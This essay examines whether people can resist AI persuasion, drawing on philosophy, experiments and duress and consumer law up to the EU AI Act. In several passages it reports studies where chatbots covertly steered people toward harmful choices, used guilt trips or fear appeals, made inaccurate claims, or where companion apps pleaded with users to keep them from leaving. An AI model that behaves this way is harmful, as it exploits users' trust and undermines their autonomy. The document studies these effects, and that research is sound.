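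In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm done by human-like chatbots usually comes from how a relationship develops, since the same sympathetic reply may console one user and entrap another. This gives some support to looking beyond single messages. A companion chatbot can gradually become a user's main source of comfort and make their human relationships seem like hard work, even if no single message looks objectionable.

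Dependence of this kind can also matter on the narrow reading. If the owner threatens to delete the companion unless she pays, he has changed her options, and the question is whether she could reasonably be expected to bear the loss. A loving human partner usually shares many of her aims, but here she is attached to the companion while its owner decides what to do with her attachment. Garnett would presumably say that she is less autonomous even if the owner never exploits that attachment, just as a slave lacks autonomy even when his master leaves him alone.

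### Influence over a population

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that we miss much of what is wrong with automated influence if we look only at its effects on individuals. They define automated influence as using AI to shape people's behaviour by analysing their data and targeting them. They accept that online advertising is not very effective on any one person and often has low stakes. But an influence with a small chance of changing each person's behaviour can have a substantial effect on a group. They call this stochastic manipulation, and object to it mainly because it gives a few people great power over everyone else.

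Suppose a million people are about to vote, and 505,000 of them favour candidate A over candidate B. B's campaign deploys a chatbot that has a 1% chance of converting each of A's supporters. We would expect about 5,050 of them to switch, so B would win by about 100 votes. If all of A's supporters could easily have resisted, the broad reading implies that they all remained independent, even though B's campaign decided the election.

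This shows that someone can have worrying power over a group even if everyone in it is independent. It doesn't refute the reasonable-resistance condition, which was never meant to measure power over elections.

However, a good leaflet could also convert 1% of A's supporters, and nobody thinks that makes leaflets illegitimate. If both campaigns had equally good chatbots, the effects might roughly cancel out. So the objection can't just be that small effects add up. It has to rely on Benn and Lazar's point that a few companies control the systems, know far more than anyone else about how well they work, and answer to almost nobody for how they use them. This is a reasonable worry, but it would apply even if the companies influenced people only by honest argument.

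They add that people tend to think others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. If I suspect that a chatbot has got to my opponents, I may stop listening to them, and this would damage democratic debate even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. (Here, too, it makes no difference whether anyone could have resisted.)

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) is more sceptical. It points out that people have always been influenced by their surroundings, and denies that a new source of influence alone endangers individual agency. This view is compatible with the structural argument, because power can become more concentrated without individuals becoming any easier to control.

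Benn and Lazar also think stochastic manipulation does not gravely wrong individuals. Suppose someone tries an unpromising trick on 100 people and it works on two. The other 98 have fairly weak complaints, and Benn and Lazar think an unlikely success can't make a complaint much stronger. This seems doubtful when a lot is at stake. If the two sent the trickster their savings and the others deleted his message, most people would think the two have a far stronger complaint.

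Their argument also doesn't apply to repeated attempts on one person. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts will produce two successes on average, whether they target 100 people once each or one person 100 times. But each of the 100 people has a 98% chance of being unaffected, while the person targeted 100 times has only a 13% chance. Their evidence that individual effects are weak comes largely from advertising, and may not apply to a chatbot that talks to the same person every night.

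### Frameworks that use other criteria

Some frameworks treat irresistibility as one warning sign among several. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) groups the reasons influence may be unethical under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity. Exogeneity covers influence that serves someone else's interests or gives one group power over another. Under agency, the paper lists five ways influence can reduce people's agency: removing options, attaching disincentives or offers to them, acting without consent, bypassing reason, and being hard to resist.

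Several of these match parts of Garnett's account, but they fit together differently. For Garnett, a person who endorses an influence is independent however hard it is to resist. In SHAPE, each item is a possible objection on its own, so an influence that is hard to resist remains a concern even if the person consents to it. This makes the framework a good checklist for designers, who can look into false alarms, but it has no method for weighing the items. It would flag both the coach and the companion if both were hard to ignore, and someone would still have to decide that only the companion is a problem. *Self++* (2026), which discusses AI in virtual and augmented reality, similarly lists influence that is difficult to resist alongside influence that is covert or replaces the user's own reasoning.

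El-Sayed and colleagues instead use resistibility to distinguish persuasion from coercion. They define persuasion as influence that people can at least theoretically resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Under these definitions, all manipulation is resistible in theory, so resistibility can't distinguish it from honest argument.

Graff holds that influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. This applies whether or not people can resist the influence. On his view, autonomy requires at least that a person can act for genuine reasons and that her decisions fit with her wider commitments and plans. One concert does little harm to Alice's autonomy. But if the site plays on her insecurity every evening and she never gets round to her French, she becomes less autonomous, even if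 she had some reason for each night out.

This explains something the reasonable-resistance condition misses. Alice's loss comes from the pattern of her evenings, and it is a loss whether or not anyone wanted her to drop her French. The view also lets us criticise a company without first finding out what it intended. But people often abandon their plans without any help from an algorithm. Graff replies that he needs only a substantially greater risk than usual, just as exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if we can't show that it caused a particular cancer. That seems right in principle, but it makes the view depend on evidence about how distracted people would otherwise be, and Graff offers his examples mostly as illustrations.

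Someone whom others control can also meet Graff's two conditions. Suppose a language school secretly pays Sharely to make Alice feel guilty on evenings when she doesn't study. Alice has good reasons to study, and studying fits her plans, so she meets both conditions. But she would be furious if she found out. She is subject to the school's will on the narrow reading, and also on the broad reading unless she could reasonably have resisted the guilt. Graff allows that autonomy may involve more than his two conditions, and independence from other people's wills seems to be part of what they leave out.

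## What experiments show about resisting AI persuasion

Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot about housing policy, and their agreement with its position rises by an average of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. All of them may have moved 10 points, or 200 may have moved 50 points while the other 800 didn't move at all. The average is the same in both cases, even though shifting everyone slightly is very different from overwhelming a fifth of them.

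The spread of changes in people's answers would help to show whether persuasion moved everyone a little or a few people a lot. Answers vary between two surveys even when nobody tries to persuade people. Suppose this ordinary variation has a standard deviation of 15 points. If persuasion moves everyone by exactly 10 points, the standard deviation stays at 15. If it moves a random fifth of people by 50 points and the rest not at all, it adds a spread of 50 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 20 points, and the total becomes √(15² + 20²) = 25. Researchers could look for this difference by comparing people who talked to the chatbot with a control group, but studies of AI persuasion mostly report averages.

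Even the full spread wouldn't show who could have resisted. The 800 may never have felt any pull, and the 200 may have willingly changed their minds after hearing a good argument. As with the pudding lovers in the cafeteria, it would help to know what people wanted beforehand and whether they managed to stick to it. It would also help to know how well they resist when someone warns them or gives them a reason to, and whether they still approve of the change once they learn how it came about. Paying people to report unchanged opinions wouldn't work, because they could change their minds and lie about it.

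### How far chatbots move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which language models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

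The experiments tested two ways an AI system might find what persuades a particular user. In one, the researchers gave models information about the participant, such as her initial opinion and her reasons for it. This increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. In the other, a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive, chose from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for models from leading developers.

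These results are mildly reassuring, but they are averages too. A tactic that adds 20 points for one person in fifty and nothing for anyone else also adds 0.4 points on average. None of the participants had the kind of history with the model that a user has with her AI companion.

Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average. Little seems to have stopped them from ignoring the chatbot or ending the conversation. On the resilience-based reading, an influence is easy to resist if resisting takes no special effort or fortitude, and these conversations look fairly easy to resist by that standard. The people who changed their minds may not have wanted to resist.

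*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people's opinions on UK policies, compared with a chat about a non-political topic. The last column shows how much further the AI moved them.

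| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

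The AI's lead over world champion debaters shows that it is very persuasive, but it doesn't show that people couldn't resist it. Someone who finds it easy to ignore a champion debater might find it nearly as easy to ignore a chatbot that is 50% more persuasive.

One result is more useful here because it counts people instead of averaging points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. So about half of the initial opponents who talked to the AI still didn't support the position. But we can't tell from this figure who moved a long way, because on a scale with its midpoint at 50, someone who moves from 45 to 55 becomes a supporter and someone who moves from 5 to 45 doesn't.

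In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 21 pence more than a control group after talking to the AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI's lead over the canvassers came largely from bigger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. This shows that AI persuasion can affect what people do with real money. But keeping a £1 bonus when a stranger asks for it by text takes little fortitude, and many donors were probably glad to give.

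### More claims than anyone can check

Both studies found that chatbots persuade people mainly by making many factual claims. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone who spent all 14 minutes checking claims, with no time for reading the AI's messages or replying, would have about 23 seconds for each claim.

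Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a version in which the AI had to match the debaters' message length and speed. It sent messages of about 55 words after a pause of about a minute and a half, instead of its usual 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

There are at least two explanations for this. The fast AI may partly overwhelm people. Saghai lists time pressure and mental overload among the things that undermine people's ability to resist, and a slower conversation gives them more time to think of objections. Or the slow AI may have given people fewer reasons to change their minds. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the speed and the amount of information together. Giving people all 37 claims slowly would help separate them.

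Claims can also be persuasive when they are false. In the same experiments, participants whose partners made a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to think the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

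In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use real information. The models' false statements look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason they persuaded people.

On the skill-based reading, an influence is easy to resist if resisting it takes no special psychological skills. This kind of persuasion looks harder to resist on that reading, because few people know enough about ten areas of policy to spot the false claims in a conversation like this. Knowledge may help, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points versus 7.0). But people could also resist without checking every claim, by remembering that the chatbot is arguing for one side and discounting what it tells them.

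### Labels, warnings and training

Telling people that an AI wrote something doesn't seem to make them discount it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so a large protective effect is unlikely.

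About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so they didn't overlook it. Older participants reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one, but the researchers found no such difference by education, party or experience with AI.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But such judgements are a poor measure of whether an argument changes people's minds.

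The null result is weak evidence about whether people could have resisted. The label gave them no reason to think the message was wrong or one-sided, and the researchers had corrected its factual errors. Someone convinced by an accurate argument shouldn't necessarily change her mind back when she learns that a machine wrote it.

Warning people about what the AI might be trying to do seems to work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change participants' minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. This warning reduced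 the change in their opinions by about 48%.

The exact fraction is uncertain. Orchinik and Rand got this figure by calculating percentage reductions for different topics and styles of argument and then combining them. When they combined the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. Some of those 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because the chatbot usually argued against people's starting positions, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again.

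Even a reduction of a quarter would be impressive for a few sentences, especially since disclosing a default rarely makes it less effective. This may be because people already know how to discount a one-sided argument but have no equally familiar way to correct for a default.

This is probably the best evidence so far that people can resist some AI persuasion fairly easily. On the skill-based reading, it suggests that many participants already had the skill and just had no reason to use it. On the resilience-based reading, it suggests that using that skill didn't take much willpower, because the warning worked without any training or encouragement.

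We don't know why warned participants still changed their minds somewhat. They may have tried to resist and failed, or thought it over and decided the chatbot had a point. Some may also have only appeared to resist because they didn't want to look gullible after reading a warning. Others may have become too suspicious and ignored good arguments along with bad ones.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This reduced persuasion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference, but they suggest that a voter who uses a campaign's chatbot might be able to protect herself without knowing exactly what the campaign wants. She would still need some reason to be suspicious.

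Training people to recognise manipulation has had less clear results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on psychological inoculation, which exposes people to weakened versions of manipulative tactics in advance. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that inoculation made them better at telling reliable from unreliable information. However, in five studies with 7,286 people, training against emotional manipulation helped people identify the tactic but made them better at judging what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

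Recognising a tactic and resisting it may therefore be separate skills, as with the worker who recognises her boss's guilt trip but still believes his story about the team. Most of this research also used static material such as posts and headlines, whereas in a conversation people have to reply while still working out whether to trust what they have just read.

### Assistants with hidden aims

In the experiments described so far, the AI openly argued for something. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead studied assistants that pretended to help. The researchers gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had four options, one good and three harmful. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that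 was over budget, and one with subscription costs that would add up over time.

Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One assistant tried to help. Another had a secret instruction to steer participants towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same instruction and a list of manipulative tactics.

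In the financial problems, people made a harmful switch in 61% of cases with the second assistant and 60% with the third, compared with 28% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% for the second assistant and 36% for the helpful one.) In the emotional problems, the figures were about 42% for both manipulative assistants and 13% for the helpful one. The differences are large, although the count includes people who switched from one harmful option to another. The helpful assistant's figures also show that people often change their minds for the worse without being manipulated.

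When the researchers asked for general impressions of the assistants in the financial problems, 13% of people with the second assistant and 29% of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The third assistant's tactics seem to have made people more suspicious without making it less effective. However, each group had only about 39 people, so these percentages represent roughly five people and eleven. We would need far more participants to find out whether those who became suspicious were better at resisting persuasion.

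The experiment doesn't show that people are unable to resist covert manipulation. On the resilience-based reading, the assistants seem to have been fairly easy to resist, since participants could have kept their original ratings. On the skill-based reading, they may have been harder to resist. Comparing a price with a budget takes no special skill, but working out that a friendly assistant is hiding something may, and most people had no reason to suspect it. Bob was in a similar position when Anna left out some of the evidence about abortion.

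The participants also had little reason to choose well. The problems were hypothetical, and the researchers paid bonuses for good conversations and finishing on time, not for good choices. Someone spending her own money might read the subscription terms more carefully.

In the financial problems, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option. This fits Garnett's claim that a sense of one's own worth makes a person harder to control. But the researchers tested many personal characteristics, so one could easily have appeared to matter by chance.

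### Guilt trips from a stranger

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tested whether its own models can manipulate people, expanding on results Google released with Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. The nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal, which was instructed to use manipulative tactics in one version but not in the other. A control group read one-sided information on cards.

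The version with manipulative instructions used a tactic such as a guilt trip or an appeal to fear in 30% of its replies about public policy, compared with 9% for the other version. But the extra tactics often made no significant difference to what people believed or did.

The subject mattered more than whether the model was instructed to manipulate. Both versions of the model beat the cards on most measures for investments and public policy. For health supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model repetitive and less engaging on health, and that the cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

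Conversations that contained guilt trips or appeals to fear were also less likely to change people's minds. One explanation is that people recognise these tactics and resent them. If so, guilt trips from a chatbot would be fairly easy to resist on both readings. But the model may have used guilt trips mainly when people already disagreed with it, in which case the guilt trips didn't cause the resistance. The researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so we can't tell which explanation is right. They also used an automated judge to identify the tactics, and its labels matched people's in only 57% of the difficult cases.

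Even if people resist guilt trips from a chatbot they just met, they may give in to guilt trips from one they have talked to every night for a year. The boss's guilt trip works partly because the worker knows him and has to see him on Monday, and an AI companion's user may feel something similar.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In the first study, the researchers collected 1,200 replies to farewell messages, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some implied that leaving would hurt the companion, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye.

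A language model played the user in these conversations, so they show what companions do but not how hard it is for a person to leave. To measure that, researchers could ask real users in the afternoon when they want to stop talking that night. They could then compare how much later users log off when the companion pleads with them than when it just says goodnight. Users who felt bad about leaving but left on time would be evidence of resilience. Researchers could then give users a brief lesson on the six types to see whether skill helps as well.

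### Whether people keep their new opinions

If people changed their minds in these experiments only because they had no chance to think, we might expect them to change back. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their later experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

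So most of the effect of a single conversation seems to disappear within a year. This matters less if the influencer only needs the effect to last a day, as when a campaign reaches a voter the night before an election.

A change of opinion may also fade because people forgot the arguments, rather than because they rejected the influence. It may last only because nobody has challenged it. To apply the conformity-of-wills condition, we would need to know what people think of the influence once they understand it.

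People's opinions of the AI before they understand it are weak evidence. In Sabour and colleagues' study, between 76% and 87% of participants described the manipulative assistants as helpful before they learned about the hidden instructions. Similarly, people in the donation experiment found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers, without knowing which they had talked to.

Researchers could get better evidence fairly easily. Those who deceive participants normally explain the deception at the end, as Sabour and colleagues did, and they could then ask participants to rate the options again. If most participants went back to the good option, this would suggest that they didn't endorse what the assistant had done, although some might switch back just because the researchers had told them the right answer.

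### Paid participants and short conversations

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer, which could bias the results. Paid participants concentrate on a chatbot that they might close after ten seconds at home. Most of them also had little at stake. Someone who tells a researcher that she now supports building more flats won't get flats next door as a result, so she has less reason to resist persuasion than she would at a planning meeting.

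Participants also chose to talk to an AI or a stranger about politics or their feelings, and people who wouldn't sign up for this may respond differently. Sabour and colleagues sensibly excluded people with current mental or physical illnesses to avoid harming them, but this means we can learn little from the study about some of the people we might worry about most. An average from healthy volunteers could hide the few people who find an assistant very hard to resist, or leave them out altogether.

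The conversations were also short, usually around ten or fifteen minutes. They can't show what happens when a system tries to persuade the same person a hundred times, like the companion app that offers a subscription every evening. People might get better at resisting with practice, or they might come to trust the system and stop resisting.

The only hint about this comes from Sabour and colleagues' experiment, in which each participant worked through three problems in about an hour. In the emotional problems, participants seemed more likely to make a harmful switch as they went on. But the result was not quite statistically significant, and they may just have been getting tired.

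## Standards of resistance in law

Legal systems have had to choose standards for how much resistance we may reasonably expect of someone, a question philosophers can leave open, because courts have to decide whether a particular person should have held out. The standards are quite different, mostly because legal systems use them to settle different questions.

### Crimes committed under threat

The Model Penal Code is a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on. Under section 2.09, someone who committed a crime because of a threat has a defence if "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist" it. Only threats of unlawful force against the defendant or another person count. The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* mentions a chiropractor who said he had filed false medical claims because a gangster threatened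 to kill him. If the gangster had threatened only to ruin his practice, he could not have used this defence, however much the practice meant to him. New York's version (New York State Senate, *§ 40.00 Duress*) is narrower because the threatened force must be physical and imminent.

The standard is mostly impersonal, though the phrase "in his situation" allows for some facts about the defendant. The drafters meant it to cover tangible things such as size, strength, age and health, but not temperament, so a defendant can cite his frailty but not his timidity.

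This line is hard to draw when a person's mental condition makes him easy to frighten. LexPlug's *Commonwealth v. Demarco Case Brief* concerns a man with a mental disability who had backed up his housemate's story to the police. The Pennsylvania rule it describes takes account of mental capacity as well as health. In *R v Bowen* (1996), the English Court of Appeal accepted recognised psychiatric conditions as relevant, but not timidity alone, or low intelligence short of mental impairment. A man with a diagnosed disorder might therefore have a defence when an equally terrified man who is merely timid does not, even if both faced the same threat of violence.

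The words "unable to resist" can't be literal, because most people who obey a gunman are able to refuse, as Frankfurt said of duress. The drafters' own reasoning suggests a looser meaning. In a passage that *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) quotes, they call the law "hypocritical" if it holds people to a standard that judges are not prepared to say they could meet themselves. Similarly, the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §702-231* justifies the defence by saying that the law should not condemn what most people would do. The test therefore depends on how much resistance one can fairly expect, so it closely resembles Garnett's condition, with an impersonal and demanding standard.

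However, the test is used to decide whether to excuse someone, which affects its details. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *§702-231 Duress*, a defendant loses the defence if he recklessly put himself where he was likely to be threatened. That may be a good reason to blame a man who joined a gang, but the gang's leader can still control him. Australia's federal code requires the crime to be a reasonable response to the threat. The Australian Attorney-General's Department explains in its guide to the code that people must sometimes endure the harm instead. The result then depends partly on what the person was told to do, as it did for the clerk told to open a safe or to shoot a colleague. This would be a flaw in a test of control, but it makes sense in a defence, because the defendant's decision to give in may have harmed someone else.

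### Contracts signed under threat

The same institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981) is an influential summary of American contract law. Under section 175, a person can cancel a contract if the other party's improper threat induced her to agree and left her "no reasonable alternative".

Each part of this rule has its own standard. Whether the threat induced her to agree is a question about her alone. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016), it makes no difference if she is unusually timid. The Restatement's official comment adds that timid people are the ones who most need protection. Whether she had a reasonable alternative is a more impersonal question. A supplier's threat to withhold goods unless the buyer pays extra is not duress if she could have bought identical goods elsewhere. Her circumstances count, such as how soon she needs the goods,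 but being too frightened to look for another supplier probably wouldn't help her claim.

American courts once spoke of threats that would overpower an "ordinarily firm man", but the old treatise reproduced in Chest of Books' *Standard For Determining Existence Of Duress* notes that few decisions actually rested on this standard. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law reports that when someone extorts a change to a contract by threatening to break it, English law requires that the victim had no reasonable alternative. In continental Europe, it is generally enough that the threat was illegal and caused the agreement, whether or not the victim had a reasonable alternative.

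Contract law is thus more lenient toward timid people than criminal law is, probably because the losses fall on different people. Excusing a frightened man who robbed a bank excuses a wrong to the bank, whereas when a court releases a frightened woman from a contract, the loser is the person who threatened her, and he can hardly complain that someone braver would have refused. Courts can evidently investigate individual fears when the only person who would benefit from ignoring them is the one who exploited them, so rules about agreements don't always need the impersonal standards that seemed necessary earlier.

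To find duress, a court must find both that the person had no alternative and that the threat was improper. Section 176 lists kinds of improper threat, such as threats to commit a crime. Wertheimer's theory similarly treats wrongfulness and compulsion as separate questions.

### The resistance requirement in rape law

Many American states once treated sex as rape only if the woman had resisted "to the utmost". In *Brown v. State* (1906), the Wisconsin Supreme Court overturned a conviction even though the sixteen-year-old complainant had testified that she screamed and struggled to get away. The judges required proof that she had resisted by every physical means in her power until the end of the assault. During the twentieth century, many states relaxed the standard to "reasonable" or "earnest" resistance, which made some allowance for danger, and many later abolished the resistance requirement.

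California removed the resistance requirement from its rape law in 1980. In *People v. Barnes* (1986), the state's Supreme Court explained that some victims freeze and that fighting back can provoke worse violence. The European Court of Human Rights held in *M.C. v. Bulgaria* (2003) that states must punish non-consensual sexual acts even if the victim did not physically resist.

Under the resistance requirement, courts treated a lack of resistance as evidence of consent, although fear explained it just as well. The requirement also made the victim's conduct the main subject of the defendant's trial and gave women a legal reason to fight back, which could get them killed. Requiring reasonable rather than utmost resistance reduced these problems but did not remove them, because jurors still compared the woman with an imagined person who fought back, and most jurors had never been in her position.

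These objections apply less to Garnett's condition than to the old rule, since a person who froze in terror would not count as independent. But the condition would be a bad test of whether somebody did wrong, because a man who gropes a stranger wrongs her even if she could easily have pushed him away.

In a duress case, the court examines the resistance of a defendant who is on trial for hurting somebody else, so it is fair to ask whether she should have held out. When courts asked the same question about the victim in rape cases, they gave the accused a defence based on her behaviour. The worry about burdening the target therefore has a precedent in law. A regulator who cleared manipulators whenever their targets could have resisted would repeat the mistake, even if the test correctly identified who was independent.

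### The average consumer

EU consumer law judges a practice by its likely effect on a hypothetical target, the average consumer. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading, aggressive and other unfair practices that are likely to lead this consumer to make a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have made. She is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. She is not a statistical average, and the European Commission points out that authorities don't have to prove that a practice changed anyone's behaviour.

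This protects less sophisticated customers only up to a point, so the directive has a special rule for vulnerable groups. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, the standard becomes the average member of that group. A salesman who targets confused pensioners can't defend himself by saying that a more alert customer would have resisted. The directive doesn't set a separate standard for a single customer with an unusual weakness.

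Critics had long complained that real people are less rational than the "average consumer" of EU law. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this complaint in *Compass Banca*, decided on 14 November 2024. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian competition authority thought this put undue pressure on them. The Court called the practice "framing", although, as the blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) notes, that word usually refers to a cognitive bias rather than a sales practice.

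The Court held that an average consumer can have cognitive biases but, according to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), added that not every risk of bias materially distorts behaviour. Offering the two products together was therefore not automatically unfair. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, welcomes the Court's statement that a practice would not be banned if it could mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer".

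Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the judgment a "cautious update", which seems about right. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, is partly critical of the judgment but agrees that it allows courts to build human limitations into the standard. An impersonal standard can describe how ordinary people do behave or how they ought to behave, and the average consumer standard has always done some of each. After *Compass Banca*, a court can accept that ordinary borrowers find it hard to turn down insurance when it comes with a loan they need, but it still has to decide how much of that difficulty they should overcome by themselves.

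The Court also let authorities make a trader who uses an unfair practice of this kind leave a reasonable interval between the two signatures, unless a milder measure would work equally well. A delay gives people a chance to resist without forbidding the sale. It may not always help, since a minute's wait did not weaken defaults in Steffel and colleagues' experiment. But a borrower who already has her loan is in a much better position to say no.

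### The ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act borrows heavily from this directive. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI practice if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to decide differently than they otherwise would have.
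4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The first condition leaves companies free to test manipulative techniques in the laboratory before a system reaches the market. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets the second as not requiring intention, although the wording seems to require it. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission accepts that a system can learn to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to. It exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. The Act can therefore apply to influence that does not subject anyone to another person's will, such as the praise that led a user to resign from her job.

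Resistance matters for the third condition, although Article 5 never uses the word. Recital 29, in the preamble, describes manipulative techniques that people are not consciously aware of, or that they are aware of but "not able to control or resist". The target's ability to resist therefore matters only if she is aware of the technique.

The recital doesn't fit the article well. Suppose a user knows exactly why her AI companion pleads with her each night, and knows what this does to her sleep, but can't bring herself to log off. By the guidelines' definition, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and the system's possible effects on one's behaviour. She understands all of that, so it is unclear how her ability to make an *informed* decision has suffered. The guidelines avoid this problem by also referring to "informed and autonomous" decisions. That is a sensible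 way to give effect to the recital, but a company facing a large fine could fairly reply that the article uses only the word "informed".

Taken literally, "not able" to resist would exclude nearly all everyday manipulation, for the reason suggested in the discussion of cocaine vouchers. The binding text sets a lower bar, "appreciably impairing", which a technique could meet by making resistance much harder without making it impossible.

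Authorities should normally assess how a technique would affect the average individual in the group it targets. But the guidelines let them consider a specific person instead when the average is hard to assess or unhelpful, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised. This is a good departure from the average-consumer standard because these systems can adapt so closely to a single user.

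### Vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. As in the first ban, the distortion doesn't have to be intended. The main difference is that this ban doesn't require showing an impaired ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, this is because such vulnerabilities already reduce that ability, and people who have them can't protect themselves as other adults might.

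Extreme poverty counts as a specific economic situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. Credulity is not on the ban's list of vulnerabilities either, although the consumer directive recognises it. So someone who talks only to a companion app is outside this ban unless she qualifies on another ground, such as being a child or disabled. The first ban can still protect her, but only if the app impaired her ability to make an informed decision. Leaving out loneliness is odd, because it is probably the weakness a companion app is best able to exploit.

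### Lawful persuasion

Neither ban covers lawful persuasion, which the guidelines describe as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. In the Commission's view, a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely consent to them. This is very close to the conformity-of-wills condition, and it matches Garnett's verdict on the man who hired a hypnotist.

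The guidelines also associate manipulation with benefiting at the target's expense, and persuasion with shared interests. This is a poor guide to control, since the friend who manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner has her interests at heart. It may do less harm as a rough guide for regulators, because they will mostly deal with companies.

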